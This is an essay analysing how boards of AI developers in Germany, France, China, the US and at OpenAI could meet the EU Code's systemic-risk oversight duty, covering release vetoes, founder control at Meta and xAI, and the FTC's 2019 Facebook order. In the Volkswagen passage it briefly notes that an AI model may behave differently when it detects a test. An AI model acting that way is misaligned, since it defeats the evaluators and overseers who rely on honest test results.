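Suppose a German stock corporation trains one of the world's most capable models. Its management board consists of a chief executive, a finance chief, a chief risk officer and the heads of research and product. Its supervisory board has twenty seats, as the Co-Determination Act requires for companies with more than 20,000 employees in Germany. Shareholders elect ten members and employees elect the other ten. The supervisory board sets up a six-member systemic risk committee.

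| Responsibility | Who holds it | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Systemic risk committee of the supervisory board | Fits exactly |
| Ownership | Head of research and head of product | Fits, as both sit on the management board |
| Support and monitoring | Chief risk officer | Fits, with a doubt about collective responsibility |
| Assurance | Head of internal audit | Fits if the auditor can report to the supervisory board |

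In a company with a separate supervisory board, that board is the management body in its supervisory function, and none of its members runs the business. The oversight part of the duty therefore applies without interpretation. The company also does not have to decide whether senior officers count as members of the management body, because the three executives it needs are already on the management board.

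The doubt about the chief risk officer comes from section 77, under which the managers run the company jointly unless the by-laws or the board's own rules provide otherwise. Most large companies give each manager a department, but German lawyers generally hold that every member keeps some responsibility for the whole company. The Code bars anyone responsible for research or products from the support and monitoring role, so on a strict reading no member of a German management board could hold it. The drafters almost certainly meant responsibility for a department. A German company could remove most of the doubt by writing the division of departments into the management board's rules, which also serve as evidence in court of who was in charge of what.

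Assurance takes more work. In Germany, the head of internal audit usually works for the management board, and the supervisory board cannot take over the audit department, because that would mean managing it. But in listed companies and some others, section 107 allows each member of the audit committee to obtain information directly from the heads of the departments that deal with the committee's subjects, which include risk management. The member must go through the committee's chair, and the management board must be told without delay.

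Only the audit committee has this right. If the company in the example assigns oversight of systemic risk to a new committee, as the Code allows, that committee has no statutory right to question the head of internal audit or the head of model testing directly. It would have to ask the management board, or rely on any of its members who also sit on the audit committee. The simplest remedy is to appoint some people to both committees.

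The company would also have little difficulty meeting the duty to oversee resources. The managers' yearly report on planning must cover finance, investment and staff, and the supervisory board could ask them to include the safety teams' share of computing power.

### Is a veto over model releases oversight or management?

The Code does not require overseers to vote on releases, but a cautious supervisory board might want to. Under Section 111, management tasks may not pass to the supervisory board, but the by-laws or the supervisory board must make certain types of transaction subject to the board's consent. Companies commonly require this consent for large acquisitions, loans and new lines of business.

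The case for treating a release veto as oversight is that it only lets the board refuse. The board cannot order the managers to release a model, tell them how to train the next one or set the price. The release of a model that reaches a new level of risk is also specific enough to include in a list of transactions that need the board's consent, and for an AI developer it matters as much as an acquisition. Rose & Partner's *German Stock Corporation Law* classes consent as part of the supervisory board's advisory role, which would place it outside management.

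The case against a veto depends on how often the board would use it. A developer may change a model many times a month, for example by adjusting its safeguards or giving it access to more software. If each change needed consent, twenty part-time supervisors would be managing the product, which section 111 forbids. A sound list of decisions that need consent would therefore cover new models above a stated level of risk. It might also cover decisions to publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, because no one can recall them afterwards.

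Germany's Federal Court of Justice went further in a 1993 judgment, holding that a supervisory board may have to require consent for a particular measure if there is no other way to prevent the managers from breaking the law. A supervisory board that learned a planned release would breach the AI Act could therefore have a duty to step in, even if releases were not on its list of measures requiring consent.

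A veto of this kind has limits:

- **Shareholders can overrule it.** If the supervisory board refuses consent, the managers may put the question to a shareholders' meeting, which can approve the release with three-quarters of the votes cast.
- **It binds only the managers.** A release without consent would still be valid towards customers, and the company's remedies would be dismissal and damages.
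- **It does not protect the managers.** They remain liable for a careless release even if the supervisory board approved it. In principle, this should make them less inclined to use the board's consent as cover.

The first limit is the most serious, because shareholders gain from a release and bear little of the harm it might do to others. But in a company with scattered owners, three-quarters is hard to reach, and a public dispute over safety would probably make most managers wait.

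### Can quarterly meetings keep up with releases?

The supervisory board of a listed company must meet twice in each half of the year. If the developer in the example releases a new model every six weeks, it has eight or nine releases a year and four compulsory meetings. Four meetings may be enough to review how the company tests its models, which is what the Code's oversight role covers, but they are too few for a board that must consent to each release. The managers would either wait weeks or press for approval in advance.

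German law allows a supervisory board to act between scheduled meetings. Any member can demand a meeting, which must take place within two weeks, and the board and its committees may decide in writing or by telephone unless a member objects. The full board must decide which types of transaction need its consent, but a committee may decide whether to approve individual transactions. Lawyers generally think the statutory quorum of three applies to such committees, so a German company could not leave the decision to a single director, whereas a Delaware company could.

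The Code requires each company to estimate in its Framework when it expects to have a model that exceeds the highest level of risk its models have reached so far. A supervisory board could put those dates in its calendar and arrange outside experts beforehand, instead of hearing about the model in the week of its launch. The estimates may be wrong because they depend on test results that nobody has yet, but even a range of months would help the board plan.

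The timetable is tighter for serious incidents. The Code gives a company two days to report to the AI Office if its model led to serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. The AI Office could know about the incident months before the supervisory board next meets. Section 90 partly prevents this by requiring managers to report important events to the chair of the supervisory board, but the chair may wait until the next meeting to tell the other members. A committee that wanted to know sooner would need its own rule that anything reported to the AI Office goes to all its members the same day.

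### Do employee members count as independent?

The Code does not require members of a board committee to be independent, so employee members can sit on it. German courts do not let shareholder representatives keep employee members off committees without good reason.

How independent the employee representatives would be in practice depends on who they are. On a twenty-seat board, three of the ten employee seats go to trade union representatives, who need not work for the company. Another goes to a member of the senior staff, who may report directly to the head of research. The other six go to ordinary employees, who are elected by their colleagues and legally protected against retaliation. The American rule on audit committees accepts such employees as long as they are not executive officers.

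Employee representatives' interests may be a greater concern than their independence. Employees lose their jobs if the company loses its customers, so their representatives have reasons to favour a release. But an engineer who has worked on model testing could tell whether a reassuring report left something out, which few outside directors could do. That knowledge seems worth having on a committee of six, especially since the shareholders' members also want the company to grow. If the full board splits evenly, the chair has a second vote in a repeat ballot, and the shareholders' side can insist on choosing the chair.

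### The German GmbH

The usual form of company in Germany is the GmbH, a limited liability company, rather than the stock corporation. A GmbH must have at least one managing director. Shareholders can give the managing directors binding instructions and can normally dismiss them at any time. A GmbH needs a supervisory board only if it has more than 500 employees. If it has up to 2,000, employees elect a third of that board and the shareholders still appoint the managing directors. If it has more than 2,000, employees elect half and the board appoints the managing directors, but the shareholders can still give them binding instructions.

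A GmbH with 300 staff could easily build a very capable model. German law makes the shareholders' meeting responsible for checking the managers, so on a literal reading of the Code, the shareholders are the management body in its supervisory function. They can both direct and oversee the managers, which closely matches the Code's definition. But the drafters are very unlikely to have meant shareholders to be the main safeguard against systemic risk.

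The GmbH could instead write a voluntary supervisory board into its articles, or set up an advisory board and present it as a "suitable independent body". Either could have real powers, including a veto over releases, but the shareholders could still abolish it by changing the articles, which normally takes three-quarters of the votes. The AI Office would have to read the articles to see what the body can do, because it could tell little from its name. If the GmbH counted as a small company, one supervisory board member could hold the oversight role, but only if the company had a supervisory board.

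Aleph Alpha, a GmbH in Heidelberg that was once Germany's main hope for a developer of large models, is unlikely to test the duty now. The Decoder's *Cohere takes over Aleph Alpha* reports that it stopped competing to build ever larger models in September 2024 and turned to software that can run other companies' models. In April 2026 the Canadian developer Cohere agreed to buy it. Aleph Alpha's shareholders were to receive about 10% of the combined company, according to a Handelsblatt report cited in CNA's *Canada's AI startup Cohere buys Germany's Aleph Alpha to expand in Europe*.

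In September, the merger of Cohere and Aleph Alpha still needed final regulatory approval, and the companies expected to complete it by the end of the year, according to ITPro's *No government or enterprise should have to choose between capable AI*. Pforzheimer-Zeitung's *Schwarz-Gruppe investiert groß in KI-Start-up Cohere* (2026) describes the merger as in effect a takeover by Cohere. The Schwarz Group, the retailer behind Lidl, owned more than 20% of Aleph Alpha and led Cohere's latest funding round. If Aleph Alpha remains a GmbH inside the new group, Cohere will be able to instruct its managers as its shareholder.

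### Mistral and the French SAS

Mistral is a *société par actions simplifiée* (SAS), a form that French lawmakers designed to let shareholders arrange a company as they like. The French Commercial Code requires an SAS to have a president, who represents it in dealings with outsiders, and reserves a few decisions for the shareholders, such as mergers and approval of the accounts. The company's articles of association set almost everything else, including whether there is a board, who sits on it and which decisions it can block.

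When the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML became Mistral's largest outside shareholder in 2025, it received a seat on Mistral's Strategic Committee for its finance chief, Roger Dassen. ASML described this as "an advisory role" in Mistral's strategy and technology decisions. Dassen has no veto, according to Clubic's *Mistral AI, championne française de l'IA*. Clubic put the three founders' combined stake at about 35.5% in April 2026. ASML invested another €400 million in September to keep its share at around 11%, according to IO+'s *ASML, Airbus and Siemens launch European tech coalition* (2026).

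Mistral's Strategic Committee might count as the management body in its supervisory function. French law allows the statutes to create such an organ, which arguably makes it one "appointed pursuant to national law". The committee must also have the power to oversee and monitor executive decisions, which is harder to establish. ASML's description covers only its own seat, and the statutes could give the committee as a whole more authority. If the committee only advises, Mistral has no supervisory function in the Code's sense and would need another organ or an independent body before it could use the presumption.

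An investor's representative can be a useful overseer. Dassen does not owe his seat to Mistral's chief executive, and ASML could sell its shares or refuse to invest more. But ASML invested partly to use Mistral's models in its own products, so a delayed release could hurt it both as an investor and as a customer. The Code does not address this conflict of interest.

French companies must file their statutes, so outsiders can see which governing bodies an SAS has. Investors often put their veto rights in a separate shareholders' agreement, which stays private. The AI Office would need both documents to judge who can stop a decision at Mistral.

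An SAS cannot list its shares on a regulated market. If Mistral went public in France, it would probably convert to a *société anonyme*, the ordinary French form for a listed company, and would then have to choose between a single board and a two-tier board structure.

### China's supervisors

Shareholders of Chinese companies long elected both a board of directors and a board of supervisors. The supervisors monitored the directors and managers but did not appoint them. Scholars often described the supervisors as weak, partly because they could not dismiss the people they monitored.

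China's new Company Law, adopted in December 2023 and in effect since July 2024, lets a company replace its supervisors with an audit committee of directors. In a joint-stock company, the committee needs at least three members, and more than half must hold no other post in the company and have no relationship with it that could affect their judgement. China's securities regulator then told listed companies to make the change by the start of 2026.

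A Chinese company with an audit committee fits the Code more easily than one with supervisors, because the Code names such a committee as an example of a suitable overseer. By law, the committee checks the company's finances and the conduct of its directors and managers, so the company would have to add systemic risk to the committee's tasks.

In China, a limited company that is small or has few shareholders may have a single director and, if all shareholders agree, no supervisor. A founder-controlled developer such as DeepSeek could therefore lawfully have no one in a supervisory function. In a gap analysis, it would have no oversight body or role to list until it created one.

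### Do two boards oversee better than one?

The two-tier board fits the Code cleanly, which would matter more if separate supervisors did the job better. Theory gives some reason to expect that they do. *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2007) models a board that both advises and monitors the chief executive. A chief executive who shares information gets better advice but also gives the board more grounds to interfere. The chief executive may therefore share little with a strict, independent board, so shareholders can do better with a friendlier one.

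In the model, assigning advice and monitoring to separate boards eases this conflict. German practice separates the two tasks less neatly, because supervisory boards also advise and their consent right combines both. A head of research who wanted quick approval for a release would still have a reason to describe the risks selectively.

France provides the best evidence because its listed companies have been free since 1966 to choose between a single board and a two-tier structure with a separate supervisory board. *Freedom of choice between unitary and two-tier boards* (Belot et al., 2014) compared the two groups. Chief executives of two-tier companies were more likely to lose their jobs after poor performance, which suggests stricter monitoring. Companies that outsiders found hard to understand tended to choose a single board, while two tiers were more common where insiders had more opportunity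 to enrich themselves.

AI developers are hard for outsiders to understand, so this pattern suggests that most would choose a single board even if the law let them decide. The study is less informative about safety because it measured the response to poor financial results, which everyone can see every quarter, whereas a dangerous model may sell well. The companies also chose their own structure, so those with two tiers may have wanted stricter monitoring from the start.

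The emissions scandal at Volkswagen, a German company, shows that a separate supervisory board can miss serious problems. In September 2015, US regulators accused the company of fitting diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and cut pollution only during the test. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. Volkswagen's supervisory board had twenty seats, half of them for employees, and members said they learned of the software only after the American authorities made it public. The deception began among engineers several levels below the managers whom the board questioned. Similarly, an AI model may behave differently when it detects a test, and a committee that sees only summaries of the results would not know.

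The two boards can also be closer than the statute suggests, as they were at Volkswagen. Ferdinand Piëch, who chaired the supervisory board until April 2015, was a former chief executive. The next permanent chair, Hans Dieter Pötsch, moved directly from finance chief to the role weeks after the scandal broke. The act normally makes managers of listed companies wait two years before joining the supervisory board, but it waives the wait if holders of more than a quarter of the votes nominate them. A developer with one dominant owner could use the same exception to put its former head of research in charge of overseeing their successor.

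The separate supervisory board did help Volkswagen recover money after its diesel scandal. In Germany the supervisory board, which includes no managers, decides whether to sue them, and since a 1997 judgment courts have expected it to pursue claims that are likely to succeed. In 2021 Volkswagen agreed settlements of about €288 million with former managers and their insurers. That was less than 1% of what the scandal had cost the company, but in the United States the board can often stop shareholders from bringing such a claim.

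Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in June 2020 after its auditors could not confirm that €1.9 billion in cash existed. Its supervisory board had only three members until 2016 and no audit committee until 2019, although journalists had questioned the accounts for years. Every German supervisory board can commission an outside investigation, but Wirecard's did not hire KPMG to conduct one until late 2019. In April 2020, two months before the collapse, KPMG reported that it could not verify much of the business.

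The German parliament responded in 2021 with a law that made audit committees compulsory at listed companies and gave their members the right to question department heads. Germany had had two-tier companies for well over a century by then, and lawmakers had evidently concluded that a separate board was not enough if it got all its information from the managers. The oversight arrangement described in the Code still does not include a right to question department heads.

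## What is board oversight worth when one person controls the votes?

The supervisory boards of Volkswagen and Wirecard failed mostly because they knew too little. When a founder runs the company and controls its votes, even well-informed directors may be unable to refuse anything, because the person they oversee decides whether they keep their seats. Meta and xAI, two of the main AI developers, are in this position. Mark Zuckerberg is Meta's founder, chair and chief executive, and xAI is now part of Elon Musk's SpaceX. Alphabet's two founders also hold most of its votes, but neither runs the company.

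### How 13% of the shares becomes 61% of the votes

Meta has two classes of shares. Class A shares are publicly traded and carry one vote each. Class B shares carry ten votes each, and Zuckerberg controls nearly all of them. The table uses share counts for 1 April 2026 from Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026), the document a US company sends its shareholders before their annual meeting.

| | Class A | Class B | Total |
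|---|---|---|---|
| Shares | 2,196,045,588 | 342,377,716 | 2,538,423,304 |
| Votes per share | 1 | 10 | |
| Votes | 2,196,045,588 | 3,423,777,160 | 5,619,822,748 |
| Zuckerberg's shares | 639,347 | 341,823,978 | 342,463,325 |
| Zuckerberg's votes | 639,347 | 3,418,239,780 | 3,418,879,127 |

Zuckerberg therefore has 13.5% of the shares and 60.8% of the votes. On the April figures, he could sell about 110 million shares, nearly a third of his holding, and still have just over half of the votes with about 9% of the shares. This is partly because Class B shares normally turn into Class A shares when their owner sells them, so each sale also shrinks the total number of votes.

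Zuckerberg's share of the votes cast is larger than his share of all votes, because some shareholders don't vote. Meta (2026) reported that holders of 92.19% of the votes took part in its annual meeting on 27 May 2026. Zuckerberg had about 66% of those votes, so he could have defeated a proposal by almost two to one even if every other shareholder taking part had supported it.

In 2025, a human rights proposal at Meta won more than 46% of the votes cast by shareholders other than Zuckerberg, according to its supporters' count, reported by the investor coalition ICCR (2026). If turnout was similar to 2026's, that would be about 16% of all votes cast. NorthStar Asset Management (2026) asked shareholders to support one vote per share, arguing that the current structure "has insulated management from accountability". That proposal could pass only if Zuckerberg voted to cut his own share of the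 votes to 13.5%.

All of Meta's directors stand for election every year for as long as Class B shares carry most of the votes. Zuckerberg can therefore choose the whole board each May, and Delaware law generally lets a majority holder remove the directors of such a board between meetings without giving a reason. He would rarely need to remove anyone, because a founder can fill a board with people he trusts before any disagreement comes up. Directors who know he can replace them may also not press a point he has already rejected, and the minutes would show little evidence of either kind of influence.

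### What the listing rules still require

Nasdaq treats a company as controlled once one holder or group has more than 50% of the votes. According to Perkins Coie, such a company does not need a majority of independent directors, a compensation committee to set executives' pay, or a nominating committee to choose candidates for the board.

Under the exemption in Rule 5615(c), a controlled company still needs an independent audit committee, because the federal rule that followed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act contains no exception for founders. The company's independent directors must also hold executive sessions, which are meetings without management. Weil's *Requirements for Public Company Boards* (2026) shows that the New York Stock Exchange also requires these sessions.

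Every founder-controlled company on a US exchange must have at least one committee of outside directors, and the Code gives an audit committee as an example of a suitable overseer. But that requirement was written for the oversight of accounts, and the founder still elects the committee's members.

Meta has chosen not to use the exemptions. Eleven of the twelve directors it nominated in 2026 are independent under Nasdaq's definition, as are all its committee members. But that definition covers a director's ties to the company much more than ties to the person who controls it. Peggy Alford, who sits on the committee that oversees generative AI, was finance chief of Zuckerberg's philanthropic organisation, the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, from 2017 to 2019. Meta also pays Stripe and Dropbox, which two other directors run, and in 2025 it bought a start-up in which Marc Andreessen's venture capital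 firm had a stake. The board considered these business dealings and decided that none of them interfered with the directors' judgement. That may well be right, but the directors who decided it also owe their seats to Zuckerberg.

### Suing a controlling shareholder in Delaware

Shareholders who cannot outvote a founder can still sue him. In Delaware, a controlling shareholder owes duties to the company and its other shareholders, and the courts have long been suspicious of deals with the controller on both sides, such as selling his own start-up to the company. Under earlier case law, courts reviewed whether such a deal was fair unless both a committee of independent directors and a majority of the other shareholders had approved it in advance. If only one had approved it, the burden of proof moved from the defendants to the shareholders who sued. The Delaware Supreme Court applied these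 rules to a wide range of deals in *Match Group* (2024), which worried many companies, according to Klehr's *Delaware Supreme Court Affirms Validity of Amendments to Section 144* (2026).

The state legislature relaxed the rule in March 2025 with Senate Bill 21. Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Rejects Constitutional Challenges to DGCL Safe Harbor Amendments* (2026) notes that many saw the bill as an effort to keep companies that were thinking of leaving Delaware. Under the amended section 144, either of the two approvals is enough to protect most deals, although a controller who wants to take the company private still needs both. If the company follows the procedure, shareholders cannot get damages or have a court stop the deal.

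Under the bill, courts must also presume that a director of a listed company has no personal interest in a deal to which they are not a party, if the board has found them independent under the exchange's rules. Only substantial, specific facts can overturn this presumption, and the controller's nomination or election of the director is not enough on its own.

Shareholders challenged the bill in *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy*, and the Delaware Supreme Court unanimously upheld it on 27 February 2026. The court held that the bill did not unconstitutionally take away the Court of Chancery's powers or cancel claims that shareholders already had. The changes also apply to past conduct, except in cases that were already pending. Shareholders can still sue for breach of fiduciary duty, but under different standards and with different remedies, according to JD Supra's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds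 Constitutionality of Amendments to Delaware General Corporation Law*.

Most of this has only an indirect effect on AI safety. The release of a dangerous model is not a deal between the founder and the company, so section 144 does not protect it, and the *Caremark* duty of oversight remains. A less noticed part of the same bill may matter more, because it limited shareholders' right to inspect company records mostly to formal documents such as minutes and board papers. Shareholders could still discover that a board never discussed a failed safety test, but they would find it harder to get messages in which a founder told a director to drop the subject. Where one person makes the decisions, the important conversations may well happen in such messages.

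### Does a founder's committee satisfy the Code?

A founder could meet the Code's wording without giving up any power. For example, he could elect eight outside directors, and the board could put three of them on a systemic risk committee. This matches the arrangement the drafters listed for oversight, because the Code has no requirements about who elects the three or who can remove them.

The argument that this is compliance only on paper depends on what happens when the committee and the founder disagree. Suppose tests suggest that a new model could help an amateur make a dangerous virus, and the committee wants three more months to work on safeguards. The founder thinks the tests are too cautious. The Code gives the committee no power to delay the release. If the board has given it a veto, the founder can elect a board that takes the veto away. The other shareholders cannot outvote the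 founder, and the committee's members know this before they decide whether to object. The AI Office would see the same organisation chart here as at Microsoft, where no single shareholder controls the votes.

Defenders of founder control have a reasonable answer, which has three parts.

Directors owe their duties to the company and all its shareholders, whoever elected them. A director who knowingly ignores a serious danger cannot use the founder's wishes as a defence. But Delaware's bad-faith standard makes liability a weak threat to directors who merely give way to the founder too easily.

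Directors' reputations are a better safeguard. Most of Meta's outside directors run or have run other large organisations, and the wealthiest can easily afford to give up the annual retainer of $50,000 and share grant of about $375,000. A founder can replace a director who resigns, but if a director of a US-listed company resigns over a disagreement about how it operates, the company must disclose the disagreement and publish any letter the director wrote about it. However, each director can use this safeguard only once, and it helps only if the director understood the problem in time.

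Meta's board argues that the share structure lets directors and managers "focus on the long term". This is partly right, because a chief executive at a company with scattered shareholders may lose the job for delaying a profitable model by six months, whereas Zuckerberg cannot. A founder who took systemic risk seriously could therefore be more cautious than almost any other chief executive. But the same security protects a founder who thinks the risk is exaggerated, and nobody in the company can correct him if he is wrong. A long horizon also gives Zuckerberg a reason to protect the value of the company, of which he owns about an eighth, but little reason to count harm to people outside it.

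The criticism that this oversight is only formal compliance seems right about the power to refuse the founder, but too strong about everything else. Even a committee that cannot stop the founder can ask for test results, record its concerns in the minutes and question the head of internal audit in private. Regulators, courts and journalists may later be able to use what it learned. A US regulator has tried protecting committee members from the founder at Meta, so there is some evidence on whether a law could do the same.

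### The 2019 order against Facebook

In 2012, Facebook (now Meta) settled a privacy case with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law. In 2019, after the Cambridge Analytica scandal over the misuse of users' data, the FTC alleged that Facebook had broken the settlement by misleading users about how much control they had over their data and what outside developers could see, and by failing to run a reasonable privacy programme. Facebook neither admitted nor denied the allegations. It agreed to pay $5 billion, about 23% of its 2018 profit, and to accept a new order lasting at least 20 years. A federal judge approved the order in April 2020.

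The FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020) reaches into the boardroom in unusual detail:

- Facebook had to create a privacy committee of independent directors who could understand privacy policies and compliance programmes.
- An independent nominating committee has the sole authority to recommend candidates for the board, and to recommend who joins or leaves the privacy committee.
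- The company had to change its certificate of incorporation so that removing a member for good-faith work on the privacy committee takes two-thirds of all the votes in existence. The same threshold applies if someone gives a different reason in order to get around the rule.
- The privacy committee meets at least four times a year. Each quarter it hears from management about compliance and risks, and also meets an outside assessor without management in the room.
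- Facebook cannot dismiss its privacy compliance officers or the assessor unless a majority of the committee agrees.
- Zuckerberg must personally certify every quarter that the privacy programme complies with the order.

The two-thirds threshold was the main limit on the founder's power. Simons, Phillips and Wilson (2019), the three commissioners who voted for the settlement, pointed out in their statement, *In re Facebook, Inc*, that the threshold was higher than Zuckerberg's share of the votes. On the 2026 figures he is 5.8 percentage points short. The two large outside investors in Meta's proxy statement, BlackRock and Fidelity's parent FMR, hold 5.2% between them, so he would need the support of both and a few others to reach two-thirds.

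The order was also carefully drafted to count all outstanding votes, so shareholders who don't vote in effect vote to keep the director. If it had counted only the votes present, Zuckerberg would have been less than one percentage point short of the threshold for removing a director at the 2026 meeting.

The clause protects members from removal, but a director's term ends every year, and the clause doesn't require Zuckerberg to re-elect the same person. To replace a member, he would need a rival candidate. The nominating committee controls the board's own list, but Meta's bylaws also let shareholders nominate candidates, and he has the votes to elect them.

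Two of the five commissioners, Rohit Chopra and Rebecca Slaughter, opposed the settlement. According to Simons and colleagues, the two objected that it left Zuckerberg in control of the board and that the FTC should have considered suing him personally. The majority replied that a court would probably not have ordered any changes to the board, because the FTC could not prove that the board's structure was illegal. They also said the order made it "much harder for Mr. Zuckerberg to steamroll the company" on privacy. Both sides had a point. The order did limit his control over one committee, but the FTC could get this only because Facebook agreed to it while facing a large lawsuit.

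### How the order worked

In May 2023, the FTC said that the outside assessor had found gaps and weaknesses in the privacy programme, and accused the company of breaking the new order. It proposed to ban Meta from profiting from the data of users under 18 and to stop it from launching new products until the assessor confirmed that the programme complied. Meta rejected the accusations and went to court to block the proceedings. The FTC's case relied heavily on the assessor, who sends reports to the regulator and must not rely mainly on what management says. The committee had received the same assessor's findings, but the problems persisted long enough for the FTC to act. The evidence is limited because nobody outside Meta knows what the committee argued for, but it suggests that sending information to the regulator did more than protecting the directors.

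In a 2019 fact sheet, the FTC promised a committee with the "sole focus" of overseeing privacy. In June 2025, Meta merged the committee responsible for privacy with its audit committee. The order itself allows a company to give the role to an existing committee, so the merger does not seem to break it, but the committee's three directors must now divide their time between privacy, the accounts, tax, cybersecurity, youth safety and generative AI. The new committee met five times in the rest of 2025. A similar rule for AI would be better if it stated whether the committee may have other work.

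### The shareholders' privacy suit

Shareholders separately sued the directors in Delaware, in a case that began in 2018. They claimed that the board had ignored breaches of the 2012 settlement, and that Facebook had overpaid the FTC in 2019 to spare Zuckerberg from personal liability. The suit concerned the years before the privacy committee existed. In 2023, the Court of Chancery refused to dismiss it.

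The trial opened on 16 July 2025. The shareholders sought about $8 billion on the company's behalf from Zuckerberg and other current and former directors and officers, who denied the claims. The two sides settled the next day, before Zuckerberg testified. The amount, $190 million, became public that November. It is less than 4% of the FTC's penalty and less than the Boeing directors' settlement.

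The suit confirms that the American duty of oversight applies in a company with a controlling founder, and to the founder himself. But it was disappointing as guidance. It took seven years, and because the parties settled, no judge decided what the directors should have done when the person who elected them was also, according to the shareholders, breaking the rules. Andreessen, one of the defendants, is still a director of Meta and sits on its risk and strategy committee.

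### Where Meta's board deals with AI

Meta refused to sign the Code in July 2025. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act, but he did not single out the board duty. The AI Office could still ask Meta who oversees systemic risk.

Meta divides the subject between several places:

- The audit and privacy committee oversees product compliance, including for generative AI, as well as the company's policies for assessing and managing risk.
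- The risk and strategy committee reviews strategic priorities and advises the board on balancing growth against "risk exposures". It met twice in 2025, after its creation in June.
- The full board oversees AI strategy, which, according to the lead independent director, Robert Kimmitt, includes the development of frontier models (the most capable ones), hiring and spending on infrastructure.

Of the three, the audit and privacy committee would fit the Code's wording best. Its members are all independent, it oversees internal audit, and the Code mentions an audit committee. But its listed task is compliance, so its members could spend their time on whether a chatbot follows privacy law and never ask whether a model could help someone attack a power grid. The risk and strategy committee has a more promising name, but its duties read mostly like those of a strategy committee. Neither committee's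 published list of duties mentions catastrophic or systemic risk. Meta's February 2025 Frontier AI Framework left the review of a model's risks to senior decision-makers at executive level.

Meta could adopt the Code's arrangement by adding a sentence to one committee's charter, which is a fair indication of how little the Code's wording requires of a founder.

### xAI and SpaceX

xAI has signed the safety chapter, which makes it a more direct test than Meta. Musk, the chief executive of SpaceX, has 85.1% of its votes. With ten votes to one, he needs to own at least 36% of the shares to reach that figure, assuming that everyone else's shares carry one vote each. His financial stake is therefore much larger than Zuckerberg's, and so is his control.

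The FTC's method would not work here, because a clause requiring two-thirds of the votes to remove a safety committee member would not restrain Musk, who has 85.1%. A 90% threshold would, since he would need the support of about a third of the other votes. A simpler rule, which works at any level of control, would require the consent of a majority of the votes that the controller does not hold.

SpaceX is a Texas corporation, so Delaware's case law on oversight does not bind its directors. A 2025 Texas law also lets listed companies require shareholders to hold a minimum stake, which can be as high as 3%, before suing on the company's behalf. In a company worth $1 trillion, a 3% minimum would be $30 billion of shares, which would exclude nearly everyone except the largest funds.

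xAI's own documents deal mainly with managers. Its August 2025 risk management framework provides for "risk owners" in areas such as weapons of mass destruction and loss of control, which corresponds to the Code's ownership role rather than to oversight. xAI also started as a Nevada public benefit corporation, with a stated public purpose, but gave up that status in 2024.

Oversight of xAI has probably improved slightly since it became part of a listed company, although the rules for listed companies do not let directors overrule Musk. As a private company, xAI did not need any independent directors. SpaceX may use the exemptions for controlled companies, but it must have an audit committee, whose members must all be independent within a year of its listing in June 2026. Its independent directors must meet without Musk, and if one of them resigns over a disagreement about how the company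 operates, SpaceX must say so publicly.

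## Who oversees risk when a nonprofit or a trust controls the developer?

A founder with most of the votes can replace the directors who are supposed to check him. At OpenAI and Anthropic, bodies with a public purpose choose most or all of the directors instead. OpenAI's is a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, and Anthropic's is the Long-Term Benefit Trust. A director who opposes a risky release therefore doesn't have to depend on the chief executive for a seat. But the nonprofit or the trust must be willing to use its power, and able to use it when employees and investors object, as OpenAI's nonprofit board tried to do in 2023.

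### The removal and return of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, the nonprofit's board dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. More than 700 of the roughly 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, unless the board resigned. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

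OpenAI's nonprofit board had the legal power to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023, and no court or shareholder overturned the decision. The board reinstated him because it would otherwise have controlled a company with almost no staff. The law firm WilmerHale later investigated and attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety, so the episode is only indirect evidence about oversight of systemic risk. Employees would probably accept a safety committee delaying one model more readily than a board dismissing their chief executive.

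*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), an unsigned student note in the *Harvard Law Review*, argues that structures meant to restrain the profit motive at companies like OpenAI and Anthropic tend to give way to it. The companies depend on investors and skilled staff, who gain when the business grows.

OpenAI's next steps partly support this view. The removal and return set off its effort to restructure, according to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. The first plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). OpenAI changed the plan after the attorneys general of Delaware and California intervened. Both officials supervise charities, and Delaware's also represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits, who in OpenAI's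 case are "all of humanity". Most companies have no public official with that role.

### What the attorneys general required

OpenAI announced its new structure on 28 October 2025. According to OpenAI, the Foundation held 26% of the operating company and Microsoft held 27%. The Foundation's control comes from a special class of shares, Class N, which gives it the power to appoint the company's directors. New share sales reduce the Foundation's stake but do not affect this power.

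Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, published her conditions in a statement. The California Attorney General (2025) set similar conditions in a signed memorandum that neither side can end alone. The table compares the main conditions with the Code.

| Subject | Condition on OpenAI | The Code |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing directors | Only the Foundation's board appoints the company's directors | No rule |
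| What directors may consider | On safety and security, only the mission | No rule |
| Stopping a release | The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt one, even if OpenAI's own thresholds would allow it | No power required |
| Information | The committee's chair can attend all meetings of the company's board and receives what its directors receive | Access that is "appropriate" |
| Separate membership | The chair cannot sit on the company's board, and a second Foundation director had to be off it within a year | No rule |
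| Resources | The company must supply the staff and services the Foundation reasonably needs, and the Foundation's board decides any dispute | The management body oversees how resources are allocated |

OpenAI must have a majority of independent directors, and only independent directors may sit on its audit and risk committee. These requirements would matter if it listed its shares, because the stock exchange would probably treat it as a controlled company and exempt it from some of the usual rules.

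The Foundation's control over directors has limits. California's memorandum gives it the "sole" power to appoint them but only "the power" to remove them. *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by Not For Private Gain, which had campaigned against the original plan, describes the power to remove directors as non-exclusive. If other shareholders can also remove directors, they could remove one they thought too cautious, although the Foundation would choose the replacement.

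The Foundation can also give up its Class N shares. It must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before it consents to certain changes, including a loss of its appointment power. This gives the state time to go to court but not a veto. According to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era*, both attorneys general made their decisions not to object contingent on the conditions and reserved the right to ask a court to intervene in a dispute.

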